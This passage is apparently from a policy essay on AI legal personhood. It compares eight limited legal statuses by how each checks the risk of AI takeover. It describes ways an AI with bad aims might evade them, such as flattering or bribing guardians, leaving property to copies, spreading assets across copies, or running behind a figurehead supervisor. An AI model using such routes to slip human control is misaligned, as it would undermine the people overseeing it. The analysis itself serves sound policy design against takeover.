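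A legislature could avoid this by banning only gratuitous suffering and by exempting shutdown, retraining and safety tests. British law similarly allows animal experiments only with a licence and only if the expected benefits justify the harm. The law would be harder to use as a shield if a public official enforced it, rather than the AI or its developer.

Hoel would rather remove the moral problem by building "qualiaphobic" AI, meaning AI that could not be conscious. In *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness*, he argues that this would keep us from creating conscious beings and then adjusting their minds until they were happy to serve us. People could then refuse to give AI rights without wronging anyone.

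Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI is not conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* (2026) considers several plans and finds immense obstacles to all of them. One is to remove the parts of a model that resemble structures scientists associate with consciousness, but a model may need those parts to reason and may develop them again. Another is to make the model more like a lookup table, which lists an answer for every question, but a complete table would be impossibly large. Even if a plan succeeded, much of the takeover argument would still stand, because that argument does not depend on consciousness.

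### Narrower kinds of status

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* recommends that societies separate the rights and responsibilities that make up personhood and confer only those that suit a particular purpose. This allows many legal statuses between none and full personhood. The table compares eight measures by which premise of the existential-threat objection each would weaken.

| Measure | What the AI could do | Premise it weakens | Main weakness |
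|---|---|---|---|
| Agency without personhood | Act for a person, never for itself | That rights lead to control | The person may die or stop paying attention |
| Liability-only status | Pay damages from a locked fund | That penalties fail, but only partly | The AI may not care about the fund |
| Guardianship | Have protections that a human enforces | That rights lead to control | The AI may win over its guardian |
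| Limited lifespan | Hold rights for a fixed period | Immortality | The AI may pass its property to a copy |
| Limit on assets | Own property up to a maximum | That rights lead to control | Each copy may own the maximum |
| No political spending | Trade, but not fund campaigns or lobbying | That rights lead to control, through politics | People may come to depend on it anyway |
| Compulsory human control | Run a business that a human can stop | That rights lead to control, and that penalties fail | The human may be a figurehead |
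| Registration | Nothing new | None by itself | Some AIs will stay hidden or abroad |

These measures limit what an AI can do if it is good at making decisions but has bad aims. They would not improve its aims or make it worse at making decisions.

Agency without personhood and guardianship leave an AI with the least power, because it owns nothing. In Alexander and colleagues' analysis of river personhood, the legal person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. An AI's guardian could work in the same way. Unlike a river, though, an AI could flatter, mislead or bribe its guardians, so they would need short terms and somebody to check their work. Alexander and Simon would let an AI choose a representative in advance for hearings about whether it should stay switched off, and that representative could be another AI. A human chosen by a court would be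 safer as a guardian who controls money.

A liability-only status deters an AI only if the AI has enough money to lose, but that money also gives it power. If a $10 million fraud has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, the AI must have at least $90 million of its own at stake for the fraud to be a bad bet. An AI with $90 million can also hire people, sue its critics and pay for a political campaign. A locked fund avoids this danger, because the AI can't spend the money on anything else, but for the same reason the AI may not mind losing it.

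Better detection eases the trade-off. If regulators caught half of such frauds, the AI would need to own only $10 million, so close monitoring can partly replace wealth as a way of keeping an AI honest.

Humans own the A-corp, so its profits belong to them even though AIs run the business. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib admit that the gains could still lead to "rampant inequality", and they look to political remedies for some kinds of disempowerment. The A-corp is therefore a better answer to the fear that AIs will own everything than to the fear that a few people will.

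A limited lifespan works like the old charters that gave companies 20 or 50 years. It would do little against a very fast-growing AI, since one that doubled its wealth every year would have about a thousand times as much after ten years. The limit would also fail if the AI could leave its property to a copy, so the property would have to go to a human owner or the state when the term ended.

Limits on assets have a similar problem. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes building limits on concentrated wealth into the software AI agents use to trade, along with progressive taxes on their earnings. But a cap of $10 million per AI would let a thousand copies own $10 billion between them. The cap would have to apply to all copies of a model together, and probably to everything under the same control.

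A ban on political spending is simpler to enforce, because campaigns already have to report many of their donors. In the United States, it might conflict with *Citizens United* if the AI acted through a company with human members. It also would not prevent the slower danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence because nobody needs their work.

Compulsory human control covers the widest range of dangers, provided the control is real. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, a supervisor who must approve each one has less than three seconds per decision. It would be better to let the supervisor inspect any decision and stop the whole business, and to make the supervisor personally liable for failing to use these powers. The law should also say who takes over if the supervisor resigns or dies, because an AI might otherwise become independent if nobody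 noticed the vacancy.

Registration does little by itself, but most of the other measures depend on it. Officials can't add up the assets of a thousand copies if they don't know the copies exist, and a victim can't sue a supervisor whose name is secret. Some developers would refuse to register their AIs, but an unregistered AI would find it hard to hold money or rent computers if banks and data centres could deal only with registered ones. An AI stronger than every government could ignore this rule, but it would still constrain any AI that relied on banks.
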